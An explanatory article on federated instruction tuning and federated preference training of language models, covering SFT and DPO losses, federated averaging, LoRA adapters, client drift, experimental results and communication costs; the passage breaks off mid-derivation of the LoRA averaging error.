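# Federated instruction tuning and federated value alignment of language models

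## Instruction tuning, preference training and federated learning: the basics

Federated instruction tuning trains a single language model on example instructions and responses that many separate parties hold. Each party trains a copy of the model on its own text and sends only the changes to the model to a coordinating computer, which merges them. Federated value alignment uses the same arrangement in a later stage of training, where the examples are judgements about which of two responses is better. Both combine two older lines of work, the fine-tuning that turns a raw language model into a usable assistant and federated learning, which Google researchers introduced in 2016 for data scattered over mobile phones.

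Suppose three hospitals want one assistant that can summarise discharge letters and pick drug names out of clinical notes. Pooling their records would give the largest training set, but *Putting the I in AML*, a review of machine learning in leukaemia care, lists privacy regulation, institutional governance and competition as obstacles. According to *Toward Federated Large Language Models in Medicine* (2026), each site usually fine-tunes a model alone, on whatever data it has. *Towards Building the Federated GPT* (Zhang, Vahidian and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar example of drug companies, whose instruction data may describe the chemistry of new compounds or the results of clinical trials.

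The hospitals have three options, which Wu, Tian and colleagues (2025) set out in *A Survey on Federated Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*. Centralised training collects all the data in one place, which often conflicts with laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. Local training keeps each hospital's data private but trains each model on a small, narrow dataset. Federated training leaves the data where it is and shares what the models learn from it. Experiments in this field therefore tend to use the other two options as baselines. A federated model has to beat local training to justify the extra effort, and centralised training shows roughly how good it could get.

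Another argument for federated training is a possible shortage of public text. *OpenFedLLM* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) cited a forecast that high-quality public text would run out before 2026, and proposed privately held data as the next source. That date has now passed, but the case for federated training doesn't really depend on the forecast, since the hospitals' records would be useful and confidential either way.

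### From a pretrained model to an assistant

A pretrained language model has learned to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) by training on a very large body of text. It acquires a good deal of knowledge this way, but isn't specifically trained to answer questions. Given a question, it may continue with more questions, because many web pages contain series of questions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the OpenAI paper on the InstructGPT models, that predicting the next token of a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

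Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) supplies the missing habit. The training data consist of instructions, each with a response that somebody considers good. In the medical setting, one example might contain a description of the task ("list the drugs in this note"), the note itself, and the list that a human annotator made. For an instruction $x$ and a response $y$ of $n$ tokens, the loss is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{j=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})$$

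where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $p_\theta(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})$ is the probability the model gives to the correct next token, given the instruction and the response so far. The sum runs over the response only. The instruction serves as context, and the model pays no penalty for failing to predict the instruction's own words. If a response has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25, their product is 0.1 and the loss is 2.30. If training raises all three to 0.9, the loss falls to 0.32.

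Good examples cost money. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and used around 13,000 prompts for this stage. Ye and colleagues cite this cost as a reason to federate, since a single client rarely holds enough high-quality examples but could contribute a few.

SFT is limited because it trains by imitation. Each instruction comes with one response to copy, and nothing in the data marks a second, equally fluent response as worse. Ye and colleagues see a gap in helpfulness, because people like some formats better than others even when the answers have the same content, and a gap in harmlessness, because a model that has learned to follow instructions may follow harmful ones too.

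Preference training addresses both with a different kind of data. A preference pair is an instruction $x$ with two responses, a preferred one $y_w$ and a dispreferred one $y_l$ ($w$ and $l$ stand for "win" and "lose"). For a request for bomb-making instructions, the preferred response would be a refusal and the dispreferred one would comply. Such data can also be easier to collect. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) observe in *Direct Preference Optimization* that people often find it easier to compare two responses than to write an expert one.

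The older method of learning from these pairs is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which begins by training a reward model. This is a second network that takes an instruction and a response and returns a single number, $r(x,y)$, meant to be higher for responses that people like more. Its training loss for one pair is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Behind the formula is the Bradley-Terry model, a standard assumption that the chance of someone preferring one response depends only on the difference between the two rewards. With rewards of 2 and 1 the difference is 1, so the predicted chance that a person prefers the first response is about 73%. To get many pairs from each prompt, Ouyang and colleagues had labellers rank between four and nine responses at a time,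 which yields between 6 and 36 pairs.

The next step trains the language model to produce responses that earn a high reward. Left to itself this goes wrong, because the reward model is accurate only for responses like those it has seen, and the language model can find odd responses that score well for no good reason. RLHF therefore keeps a frozen copy of the model as it stood before this step, normally the one that SFT produced. This copy is the reference model, and the objective subtracts a penalty for drifting away from it:

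$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, and KL (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the trained model's own responses. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. For example, suppose a response has a reward of 3 and $\beta$ is 0.1. If the trained model is about 148 times as likely as the reference model to give this response, the log ratio is 5, the penalty is 0.5 and the net reward is 2.5. Rafailov and colleagues add that the penalty preserves variety, because without it the model can collapse to a single high-scoring answer.

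The InstructGPT experiments are good evidence that both stages matter. Labellers liked the outputs of plain GPT-3 least. A carefully written prompt improved them, SFT improved them further, and RLHF did best. Labellers even preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with both stages to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. However, RLHF lowered scores on some standard language benchmarks until Ouyang and colleagues mixed ordinary pretraining text back into the training data.

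Ouyang and colleagues state that their procedure fits the model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their own labellers and researchers, rather than to human values in general. Even these labellers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. Federated value alignment could draw on a much wider set of people, but it would then have to deal with their disagreements.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) removes the separate reward model but keeps the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues derive it from the best solution to the RLHF objective above, in which the reward of a response depends on how much more probable the trained model makes it than the reference model does. The reward can therefore be computed from the two models' probabilities, so DPO trains directly on preference pairs, with a loss much like the reward model's. Each step makes the preferred response more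 likely and the dispreferred one less likely, with larger updates for pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round.

In experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as RLHF. Developers still use it. *Jais 2* (2026) reports using DPO to train a family of Arabic-centred models, and names Qwen 3, Llama 4 and Phi-4 among the open models also trained with it. SFT usually still comes first. *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (2026) explains that SFT makes the reference model match the preference data better, which makes DPO more stable and more effective.

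### One round of federated averaging

None of this requires the data to be in one place. McMahan, Moore and colleagues coined the term "federated learning" in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016) for a task that a loose group of devices solves with a central machine coordinating them. The parties that hold data are the clients, and the coordinator is the server. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues later broadened the definition in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) to cover organisations as well as devices. Raw data must stay with the clients, which send only focused updates meant for immediate merging.

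The basic algorithm is federated averaging (FedAvg), and it works in rounds. One round goes as follows.

1. The server sends the current shared model to the clients taking part.
2. Each client trains its copy for a number of steps on its own data.
3. Each client sends its changed parameters back to the server.
4. The server takes a weighted mean of what it receives, and the result is the shared model for the next round.

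In symbols, if client $k$ holds $n_k$ examples, the participating clients hold $n$ between them, and client $k$ returns parameters $\theta_k$, the new shared model is

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, \theta_k$$

If the three hospitals hold 1,000, 3,000 and 6,000 examples, their weights are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. If they return values of 0.20, 0.50 and 0.40 for one parameter, the server computes 0.02 + 0.15 + 0.24 = 0.41, whereas a plain average would give about 0.37. The largest hospital has more weight than the other two together, which makes sense if every example is equally valuable but is harder to defend if the smallest hospital treats patients the others never see. The weights also depend on which hospitals take part in each round. If the largest hospital misses a round, the other two get weights of 0.25 and 0.75.

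The algorithm does not specify the loss in step 2. With the SFT loss, the procedure is federated instruction tuning, and with a preference loss it is federated value alignment.

Averaging the parameters of two neural networks may not produce a useful network. McMahan and colleagues trained two small networks to recognise handwritten digits, each on a separate set of 600 images. The averaged network performed badly when the two had started from different random parameters, but when they had started from the same ones it did markedly better on the full training set than either network alone. FedAvg gives every client the same starting point in each round, and fine-tuning has the further advantage that this starting point is a model that already works.

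Clients take many training steps between exchanges because communication was the main bottleneck in the original setting. McMahan and colleagues report that this cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100, compared with sending an update after every step. The hospitals' text stays on site, but *Personalized Federated Direct Preference Optimization via LoRA Adapters* (2026) warns that an attacker can sometimes recover parts of it from the updates.

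### A few organisations or many devices

A federation of a few organizations, such as three hospitals, is called cross-silo, and a federation of many devices, such as a million phones, is called cross-device. Avent and colleagues compare the two in detail, and the main differences are as follows.

| | A few organisations | Many devices |
|---|---|---|
| Typical number of clients | 2 to 100 | up to 10 billion |
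| Availability | nearly always online | only a fraction online at any time |
| Participation | the same clients can join every round | most clients join once at most |
| Reliability | few failures | 5% or more drop out of a round |
| Main bottleneck | computing or communication | usually communication |

The boundaries are loose. *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (2021) allows for hundreds of organisations and notes that each device may hold less data than an organisation. Google's phone keyboard was an early cross-device product, but its models were tiny by today's standards.

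Federated training of language models with billions of parameters is easier between organisations than between phones. Wu and colleagues measured about 52 GB of memory use when fine-tuning all 7 billion parameters of LLaMA2-7B, while phones and similar devices have between 4 and 12 GB available. Zhang and colleagues wrote with billions of devices in mind, yet each simulated client in their experiment used 23 GB of memory on a 24 GB graphics card, which a hospital can buy. Ye and colleagues, who also worked on single graphics cards, judged training between organisations to be feasible already and expected phones to need smaller, compressed models.

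### Why clients send adapters

The other difficulty is sending a whole model back and forth. *Why Distributed LLM Post-Training and Decentralized Alignment Are Now Essential* (2026) estimates that a model with 70 billion parameters requires about 280 GB of data transfer per client per round, at four bytes per parameter. Most work in this field avoids sending the whole model by using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced in *LoRA* for centralised fine-tuning.

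A language model consists largely of big matrices of numbers. LoRA leaves each such matrix $W$ frozen and learns a correction to it, so that the model computes with

$$W + BA$$

in place of $W$. If $W$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ has $d$ rows and only $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns. The number $r$, called the rank, is small, often 8 or 16. The pair $B$ and $A$ is the adapter. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, full fine-tuning changes about 16.8 million numbers. An adapter of rank 8 has 2 × 8 × 4,096 = 65,536, or 256 times fewer. The price is that $BA$ can express only a limited family of changes. Hu and colleagues bet that fine-tuning needs only such changes, and in their tests LoRA matched or beat full fine-tuning on several models, including GPT-3.

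Two details of the design suit federated training. Because $B$ starts at zero, $BA$ does too, so every client begins with exactly the pretrained model. After training, one can add $BA$ to $W$ once, so the finished model runs as fast as the original.

In a federation, each client keeps a frozen copy of the base model and exchanges only the adapter with the server. Zhang and colleagues sent 17.9 million parameters for a 7-billion-parameter model, or 0.26% of the total. Ye and colleagues used rank-8 adapters and sent 4.2 million of 6,738 million parameters, about 0.06%. At four bytes per parameter, the rank-8 adapter is 17 MB and the full model is 27 GB. McMahan and colleagues assumed that a phone could upload at most 1 MB per second. At that speed, uploading the adapter takes 17 seconds and uploading the full model takes seven and a half hours.

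LoRA also saves memory, because training needs extra storage for every parameter it changes. For GPT-3, Hu and colleagues cut training memory from 1.2 TB to 350 GB. The remaining 350 GB is the frozen model, which a client still has to hold and run, so adapters largely solve the traffic problem but only part of the hardware problem.

### The two-stage pipeline and its origin

Together, these pieces form a two-stage pipeline. The clients first run rounds of SFT on a pretrained model until the shared model follows instructions. The server then freezes a copy of that model as the reference, and the clients run further rounds on their preference pairs. In *On the Evolution of Federated Post-Training Large Language Models*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025) justify the second stage in the same way as for centralised models: after federated SFT alone, a model may still give poor or even harmful answers.

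Federated instruction tuning came before federated preference training. Zhang and colleagues published FedIT in May 2023 as the first use of federated learning for instruction tuning. It combined FedAvg with LoRA and the SFT loss. Neither FedIT nor the other software frameworks of the time had a preference stage. In February 2024, Ye and colleagues added one with OpenFedLLM, which offered both stages and seven federated algorithms in one codebase. They chose DPO over RLHF because RLHF would have required federated training of a reward model before the main training could begin. RLHF is also prone to instability, which is a bigger problem when a restart involves every client.

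OpenFedLLM, however, tested federated SFT and federated preference training separately. Its SFT experiments started from the pretrained Llama2-7B, while its preference experiments started from a different model that others had already instruction-tuned conventionally. The experiments therefore leave open how well preference training works on a model produced by federated SFT. More than two years later, *Distributed Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) presented what it describes as the first theoretical analysis of DPO across clients.

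## Running supervised fine-tuning across clients, round by round

The SFT stage needs little mathematics beyond the loss and the averaging formula above, but the clients have to agree on most of the settings in advance, although none of them can see all the data. Three experiments show how far these settings can vary. The two early ones, FedIT and OpenFedLLM, used base models that developers have long since replaced. The third, *Towards the Next Frontier of LLMs, Training on Private Data* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Zuazua and colleagues, 2026), is a benchmark from Sherpa.ai, a company with its own federated learning platform.

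| | FedIT | OpenFedLLM, general data | Sherpa.ai benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | LLaMA-7B | Llama2-7B | nine models, 1.5 to 9 billion parameters |
| Clients per round | 5 of 100 | 2 of 20 | 5 of 5 |
| Rounds | 20 | 200 | 4 |
| Each client's work per round | one pass over its data | 10 training steps | one pass over its data |
| Adapter rank | 8 | 32 | 32 |

### Base model, template and adapter

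All clients have to start from the same base model, because an adapter corrects particular matrices and is useless with different ones. The choice of model strongly affects accuracy. On MedQA, a set of questions from medical board exams, Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues got 71.4% accuracy from federated training of II-Medical-8B, a model already specialised in medicine. The general-purpose Qwen3-8B reached 68.3% and the much smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B reached 53.2%. Training Qwen3-8B centrally instead added only 1.3 points. Smaller models need less memory, though. The three models needed about 36, 29 and 10 GB per client, so the hospital with the weakest graphics card limits the choice for everyone. QLoRA, which stores the frozen model at lower numerical precision, cut Qwen3-8B's requirement to 21 GB but lowered its accuracy by 1.4 points on MedQA and 3.5 on MedMCQA, a larger set of medical entrance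 exam questions.

A prompt template is the fixed wording that surrounds every instruction. FedIT and OpenFedLLM both took theirs from Alpaca, an early instruction-tuned model. The template has a sentence introducing the instruction, then headings for the instruction and the response. FedIT also has a version with a third heading for supporting text, such as a clinical note. If one hospital puts its notes under that heading and another pastes them into the instruction, the shared model has to learn two formats.

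A mild form of this problem appeared in a single-machine experiment in *A Measured Communication-Quality Frontier for Federated LoRA Fine-Tuning with Adaptive Phase-Switching* (Franklin, 2026). In one dataset, 913 of 3,000 training examples had a context heading that the test prompts left out, so part of the test used an unfamiliar format. The clients should also agree on which tokens the loss covers. Franklin's loss includes the instruction, whereas Ye and colleagues and Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues train on the response alone.

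Raising the adapter's rank gives it more capacity, but doubling the rank also doubles the upload. In a language-modelling test in *Parameter-Efficient and Personalized Federated Training of Generative Models at the Edge* (2025), most of the gain came between ranks 2 and 8, with little more up to 32. Ye and colleagues used rank 32 for most of their SFT runs and 16 for medical data. Training all the parameters usually gives better results than training a small part of them, as Guo and colleagues note, but few clients have the resources to do it. IA3 trains very few parameters, learning only numbers that scale signals already present in the network. With Qwen3-8B, it reached 62.9% on MedQA, compared with 68.3% for LoRA.

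### Choosing clients for a round

Once the clients agree on the settings, the server picks the participants for the first round. Five hospitals can all take part in every round, but with a hundred clients this gets slow because each round lasts until the slowest client finishes, which Wu and colleagues call the straggler effect. Sampling a few clients keeps rounds short but may leave some data unused. FedIT drew 5 of 100 clients in each of 20 rounds. If the draws were independent, a given client had a 0.95²⁰, or 36%, chance of never taking part. OpenFedLLM's general experiment drew 2 of 20 clients in each of 200 rounds, so each client joined about 20 times and had practically no chance of never taking part.

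Zhang and colleagues suggest that a server could choose clients by their data and computing resources, but their released code picks them at random. A server that favoured fast clients would finish sooner, but the model would learn mostly from well-equipped hospitals.

### How long each client should train

Each selected client trains its adapter for several steps before sending back its update, which reduces communication. However, clients with different data move towards different solutions, a problem known as client drift, and the average of those solutions may not be a good one.

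When clients train for many steps between rounds, averaging their models can miss the optimum of the pooled loss, even if the model has only one parameter $\theta$. Suppose the first client's loss is $(\theta-10)^2$, the second's is $4\theta^2$, and the server gives them equal weight. The pooled loss, their sum, is lowest at $\theta = 2$. If both clients train until they reach their own optimum, they return 10 and 0, and the server computes 5. Further rounds don't help, because the clients end up at 10 and 0 again. If they instead start at 2 and take one step with a learning rate of 0.1, they return 3.6 and 0.4, which average to 2, so the shared model stays at the pooled optimum.

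In experiments with real models, a moderate amount of local training per round tends to work best. With LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct and a set of commonsense questions, *Federated Sketching LoRA* (2025) found that increasing local steps from 10 to 20 and then to 100 reduced the number of rounds needed, but increasing them to 200 brought no further gain. The optimum can be much lower when clients' data differ and also change over time. *Continual Learning with Elastic Regularization and Synthetic Replay for Federated MLLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained image-and-text models on a stream of social events, and every method did best with one local pass over the data. The effect of local training also depends on how the server combines adapters. With the total amount of training held constant, *Convergence Analysis of Aggregation-Broadcast in LoRA-enabled Distributed Fine-Tuning* (2025) found that one combining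 method steadily lost accuracy as local passes rose from 1 to 10, while another was more stable.

"One pass" is a poor unit for comparing experiments because it can mean very different amounts of training. A FedIT client had about 150 examples on average, so one pass in batches of 32 took about five steps. The Sherpa.ai benchmark split MedMCQA's more than 194,000 questions among five clients and used batches of four, so one pass took each client thousands of steps. Qwen3-8B still scored 71.8% there, compared with 74.6% under centralised training. Long local training does little harm if the clients' data produce roughly similar model updates.

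### FedProx, SCAFFOLD and server momentum

Several algorithms try to limit drift without giving up long local training. *Distributed Learning with Selective State Space Models* (2026) sets out two of them, FedProx and SCAFFOLD, both from 2020. FedProx adds a penalty to each client's loss:

$$\frac{\mu}{2}\,\|\theta - \theta^{r}\|^2$$

where $\theta^r$ is the shared model at the start of round $r$ and $\mu$ sets the strength. With $\mu = 0$ this is plain FedAvg, and with a very large $\mu$ the clients hardly move. In the one-parameter example, $\mu = 8$ makes the shared model settle at about 2.9, much closer to the correct 2 than FedAvg's 5, although it needs several rounds to get there. The server's part doesn't change.

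SCAFFOLD corrects the direction of each local step. Every client keeps a record $c_k$ of its own typical gradient, the server keeps an average $c$ over all clients, and each client replaces its gradient $g_k$ with

$$g_k + (c - c_k)$$

At $\theta = 2$ the two clients' gradients are −16 and 16, and their average is 0. The correction turns both into 0, so both clients stay at the right answer however many steps they take. But clients must exchange these records as well as their adapters, which roughly doubles the traffic, and if a client rarely joins, its record goes out of date. SCAFFOLD can also work badly with optimisers that rescale every gradient, such as AdamW, the usual choice for language models. In *Protocol Choices Matter More Than the Aggregation Algorithm* (2026), a study of predicting deaths in hospital, SCAFFOLD was the best algorithm by small margins but collapsed when the clients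 used an adaptive optimiser. Ye and colleagues, however, ran it with AdamW and got good results.

Server momentum changes only the combining step. In FedAvgM, the server computes the clients' average change $\Delta_t$ and adds a fraction $\beta$ of its own previous step:

$$v_t = \beta v_{t-1} + \Delta_t, \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + v_t$$

Server momentum helps when only a few clients take part, because the average change from two hospitals may reflect those two more than all twenty. With $\beta = 0.5$, an average change of 0.2 followed by one of −0.1 gives steps of 0.2 and 0, so the second pair of clients stops the movement without reversing it. FedAdagrad, FedYogi and FedAdam also scale each parameter's step according to the size of its past changes. They have a server learning rate that needs tuning, and Ye and colleagues chose values from 0.0001 to 0.01.

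### FedIT's experiment

FedIT used plain FedAvg. Zhang and colleagues took Dolly-15k, about 15,000 instructions and responses written by employees of the software company Databricks, and divided it among 100 simulated clients. The clients had different amounts of data and different mixtures of tasks, such as brainstorming, classification and answering questions about a given text.

GPT-4 compared the federated model with one rival at a time on 20 questions of types absent from the training data. It scored each answer from 1 to 10, for a maximum total of 200, and Zhang and colleagues averaged three ratings per pair.

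| Rival | Rival's score | Federated model's score |
|---|---|---|
| Centralised training | 142.2 | 130.7 |
| Local training on classification and brainstorming | 121.3 | 131.8 |
| Local training on brainstorming | 120.0 | 131.0 |
| Local training on closed question answering | 116.1 | 129.0 |
| LLaMA-7B without tuning | 114.0 | 131.7 |

Federated training beat local training by 10 to 13 points and achieved roughly 60% of the improvement from centralised training. The federated model's own score varied by almost 3 points depending on which model it was compared with, so differences of that size mean little. The larger gaps are harder to dismiss, although the evaluation used only 20 questions and model-assigned scores have their own weaknesses.

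Zhang and colleagues attribute the federated model's lead over the local models to the variety of instructions across clients. That is plausible, but the local models also had far less training. Each made one pass over one client's data, while the federated model was trained with 100 such passes, five in each of 20 rounds, so the experiment can't separate the effect of variety from that of quantity. Zhang and colleagues blame the remaining gap between federated and centralised training partly on clients learning different things from their data. Sampling may also have contributed, since the centralised model saw every example and the federated model probably missed about a third of the clients.

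### OpenFedLLM's comparison of seven algorithms

FedIT left open whether another algorithm would work better than FedAvg. Ye and colleagues tested seven algorithms, each in separate experiments on general, financial, medical and programming data. The general experiment used 20,000 examples from Alpaca-GPT4, a set of instructions with responses by GPT-4. The local baseline was a model trained on a single client's share of the data, about 1,000 examples in the general experiment.

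The table gives one average or representative test score per subject. For MT-Bench, a judge model grades two-turn conversations from 1 to 10. The financial and medical columns show the average percentage of correct answers across four financial tests and nine medical ones. The programming column shows the percentage of Python tasks solved on MBPP.

| | General (MT-Bench) | Finance | Medicine | Programming |
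|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local training | 2.84 | 69.9 | 39.8 | 16.8 |
| FedAvg | 3.35 | 79.1 | 44.6 | 23.1 |
| FedProx | 3.20 | 79.0 | 44.6 | 22.9 |
| SCAFFOLD | 3.49 | 80.7 | 44.3 | 23.8 |
| FedAvgM | 3.46 | 79.9 | 44.3 | 22.8 |
| FedAdagrad | 3.35 | 79.7 | 44.6 | 24.4 |
| FedYogi | 3.24 | 75.8 | 42.5 | 22.6 |
| FedAdam | 3.41 | 75.7 | 43.4 | 23.6 |

Every algorithm beat local training in every column. FedAvg's gain was 18% on MT-Bench and between 5 and 9 percentage points elsewhere. Local training did better on some individual tests, such as BBH, a set of reasoning problems, where it scored 32.5 and FedAvg scored 32.2. On three of the financial tests, FedAvg also beat GPT-4, by 83.2% to 73.1%, while local training did not. The task was to label the sentiment of financial texts, and the federated model had trained on thousands of such labels, so a specialised model beat a general one that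 is now several generations old.

SCAFFOLD did best on general and financial data, FedAdagrad did best on programming, and three algorithms tied on medicine. Most of the differences between the algorithms are much smaller than the gain over local training, and the results have no error bars. Ye and colleagues also split each dataset at random, so the clients in a given experiment had similar data and there was little drift to correct. In a further test, each client had data on one subject, so the clients differed, but this test used only FedAvg.

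*Personalized Federated Learning for Gradient Alignment* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports the missing error bars, using four clients that each had a different task. On Dolly-15k with Llama-3.2-1B, FedAvg, FedProx, SCAFFOLD and FedYogi scored between 36.3 and 37.5 on overlap with the reference answer. The 95% confidence intervals extended 2 to 4 points either side, so the four methods effectively tied. On the FLAN dataset, FedYogi scored far below FedAvg with the same model (28.9 versus 37.0) but slightly above it with OPT-1.3B (49.7 versus 47.0).

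Results for FedProx also conflict. In *EdgeFlowerTune* (2026), it had the best accuracy on four of the tasks tested with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model small enough for phones. It also won 7 of 16 settings in *Med-MMFL* (2026), a benchmark of medical images and other records, mostly where clients' data differed. But in *An Empirical Study and Open Testbed for Federated Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), where clients taught a robot model different tasks, FedAvg succeeded in 97.5% of trials and FedProx in 94.25%. The paper's explanation is that the clients needed to move far from the shared model, and FedProx's penalty for doing so held them back. FedAvg is therefore a sensible default, and the other methods are worth trying if there is time to tune them.

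### Results with newer base models

The Sherpa.ai benchmark repeats the comparison of local, federated and centralised training on newer models, using FedAvg throughout. The table shows accuracy with LoRA on MedQA and Financial PhraseBank (FPB), a set of news sentences that experts labelled positive, negative or neutral. The local figure is the average across five clients.

| | MedQA: local | federated | centralised | FPB: local | federated | centralised |
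|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 55.4 | 68.3 | 69.6 | 69.1 | 86.3 | 87.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.9 | 65.1 | 65.6 | 61.2 | 84.6 | 86.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 56.8 | 66.5 | 67.5 | 66.1 | 85.2 | 85.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 42.7 | 53.2 | 51.2 | 63.7 | 83.1 | 87.3 |

Federated training comes much closer to centralised training here than it did in FedIT. All clients took part in every round, which removes one of FedIT's disadvantages. But FineMedLM-o1, another medical model, scored 12 points lower on MedMCQA with federated training than with centralised training. The experiments used a single random seed, so the cases where federated training scored slightly higher, such as Qwen2.5-1.5B on MedQA, may well be due to chance.

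The gain over local training may be inflated. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues made the clients differ by giving them different proportions of answer labels. For the medical questions, one client had more questions whose correct option was A, and another had more whose correct option was C. Real hospitals differ in their patients and paperwork, but have no reason to differ in this way. A local model could learn to favor "A", which would lower its score for reasons unrelated to medical knowledge. The answers are also single letters, so a good result doesn't show that the model can write a discharge summary.

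*Flow of Knowledge* (2025) used whole medical question sets in different languages, which is closer to how real hospitals differ. Local training was surprisingly useful, since tuning on the English questions alone raised accuracy on the Chinese ones by 5.2 points. With Qwen3 models and Llama-3.1-8B, federated training mainly made results more even across question sets by raising the score on the weakest one. *Pub2FedIE* (2026) uses the newer Qwen3.5 to extract information from clinical text, and tests preparing the adapter on public biomedical data before the federated rounds begin. One version of this step gained 1.4 points in one setting and 0.4 in another over the best result without it.

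### What a run sends over the network

Ye and colleagues reported 4.2 million parameters for their rank-8 adapter, which is consistent with adapting two matrices in each of Llama2-7B's 32 layers (32 × 2 × 65,536 = 4,194,304). They used rank 8 for preference training and rank 32 for SFT. If the rank-32 adapters were attached to the same matrices, they had four times as many parameters, about 16.8 million. At four bytes per parameter, the adapter sizes are as follows.

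| | Rank-32 adapter | Full model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 16.8 million | 6,738 million |
| One upload | 67 MB | 27 GB |
| Time at 10 megabits per second | 54 seconds | 6 hours |
| One client over 20 rounds, both directions | 2.7 GB | 1.1 TB |
| Whole run of 200 rounds with 2 clients each | 54 GB | 21.6 TB |

The adapter is about 400 times smaller. The speed in the table is somewhat high for weak connections. Wu and colleagues cite a 2023 report in which Cisco, a maker of network equipment, said that about 30% of edge devices (phones, sensors and the like) still relied on 2G or 3G networks slower than 10 megabits per second.

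Running fewer rounds reduces data transfer as much as using smaller adapters does. The Sherpa.ai benchmark's adapters for Qwen3-8B were larger, at about 160 MB per client in each direction per round, but four rounds with five clients transferred only about 6 GB in total. IA3 needed only about 2 MB per client in each direction, so its lower accuracy may be acceptable for clients with very poor connections.

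Clients can also reduce traffic by freezing the matrix $A$ and training and sending only $B$. This avoids an error that arises when a server averages the two separately. Franklin measured the bytes in a federation training TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, and found that $B$ took 3.2 MB of the adapter's 9.0 MB, or 36%. $B$ takes up less than half because one of the two adapted matrices in each layer has 2,048 columns but only 256 rows, which makes its $B$ much smaller than its $A$. Freezing $A$ from the start reduced traffic over the whole run by 62%. Training both $A$ and $B$ until progress slowed and then freezing $A$ reduced it by 40.5% and gave a slightly better model.

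### Weighting clients by examples, tokens or steps

When the adapters arrive, the server has to weight them. FedAvg normally weights clients by their number of examples, which works well if the examples are similar in length, but instruction examples often aren't. In OpenFedLLM's datasets, the average response had 3 tokens in the financial set and 181 in the mathematical one.

Suppose a financial client and a mathematical client each have 5,000 examples. The financial client's responses contain 15,000 tokens in total, and the mathematical client's contain 905,000. Weighting by examples gives each client 50%. Weighting by tokens gives the financial client 1.6% and the mathematical client 98.4%. If the financial client returns 0.20 for some parameter and the mathematical client returns 0.60, the shared value is 0.40 when weighted by examples and 0.59 when weighted by tokens.

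If clients minimise the average loss per token, as training software commonly does, weighting by tokens imitates centralised training in which every token counts equally. Weighting by examples treats every instruction as equally important, which is reasonable because a three-token label can contain as much expert judgement as a page of algebra. Example weights seem safer when clients have different kinds of task, because token weights would leave the financial client with almost no influence. But example weights don't guarantee equal influence. If the loss is a sum over tokens, as in the SFT formula above, long responses produce larger gradients before the server does any weighting, although an adaptive optimiser cancels much of this difference.

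Frameworks weight clients differently by default, and a user may not notice. In Flower, a widely used open-source framework, *FedAvg* weights clients by a number called "num-examples" unless the user names another one, so clients can report token counts instead. NVIDIA's FLARE framework defaults to the number of training iterations a client ran in the round, as shown in *Source code for nvflare.app_common.aggregators.weighted_aggregation_helper*. This is nearly the same as counting examples if every client makes one pass over its data with the same batch size, but it gives all clients equal weight if each runs a fixed 10 steps. OpenFedLLM combined fixed steps with example weights, so under its rule a hospital with 6,000 examples and one with 1,000 would each process 160 examples per round, but the first would count six times as much.

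### Software for SFT and for preference training

A team that wants to run both stages of the pipeline has less choice than one that only needs SFT.

| Software | SFT | Preference training |
|---|---|---|
| Shepherd, FedIT's code | yes | no |
| FederatedScope-LLM, as of February 2024 | yes | no |
| FATE-LLM, as of February 2024 | conventional tasks only | no |
| OpenFedLLM | yes | yes, with DPO |
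| NVIDIA FLARE | yes | none in its guide |
| Flower | with the user's training code | with the user's training code |

Shepherd and OpenFedLLM are research tools. Shepherd simulates the clients one after another on a single machine, which helps compare settings but leaves out the delays and dropouts of a real network. FLARE can connect separate sites. NVIDIA's *Federated LLM Fine-Tuning* describes SFT of the whole model or selected layers, LoRA and similar adapters, and prompt learning, which trains a short artificial prefix and keeps the model frozen.

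The missing preference stage is a smaller obstacle than the table suggests. In FLARE, a client's script receives the shared model, runs an ordinary training loop and sends the result back. Flower's averaging code combines arrays of numbers regardless of which loss produced them. A team could therefore replace the SFT loop with a DPO loop, but it would have to write and test the new loop itself, including the handling of the reference model.

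## Combining LoRA adapters on the server

If clients train all of a model's parameters, the server can simply average what they return. With LoRA, a client's change to a weight matrix is the product $BA$, but the server receives $B$ and $A$ separately. FedIT averages all the $B$s, averages all the $A$s and sends back the two results. The shared model therefore changes by the product of the two averages, which generally differs from the average of the clients' products.

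### The error from averaging B and A separately

Take two clients with equal weight. The average of their updates is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(B_1A_1 + B_2A_2)$$

whereas averaging the matrices separately and then multiplying gives

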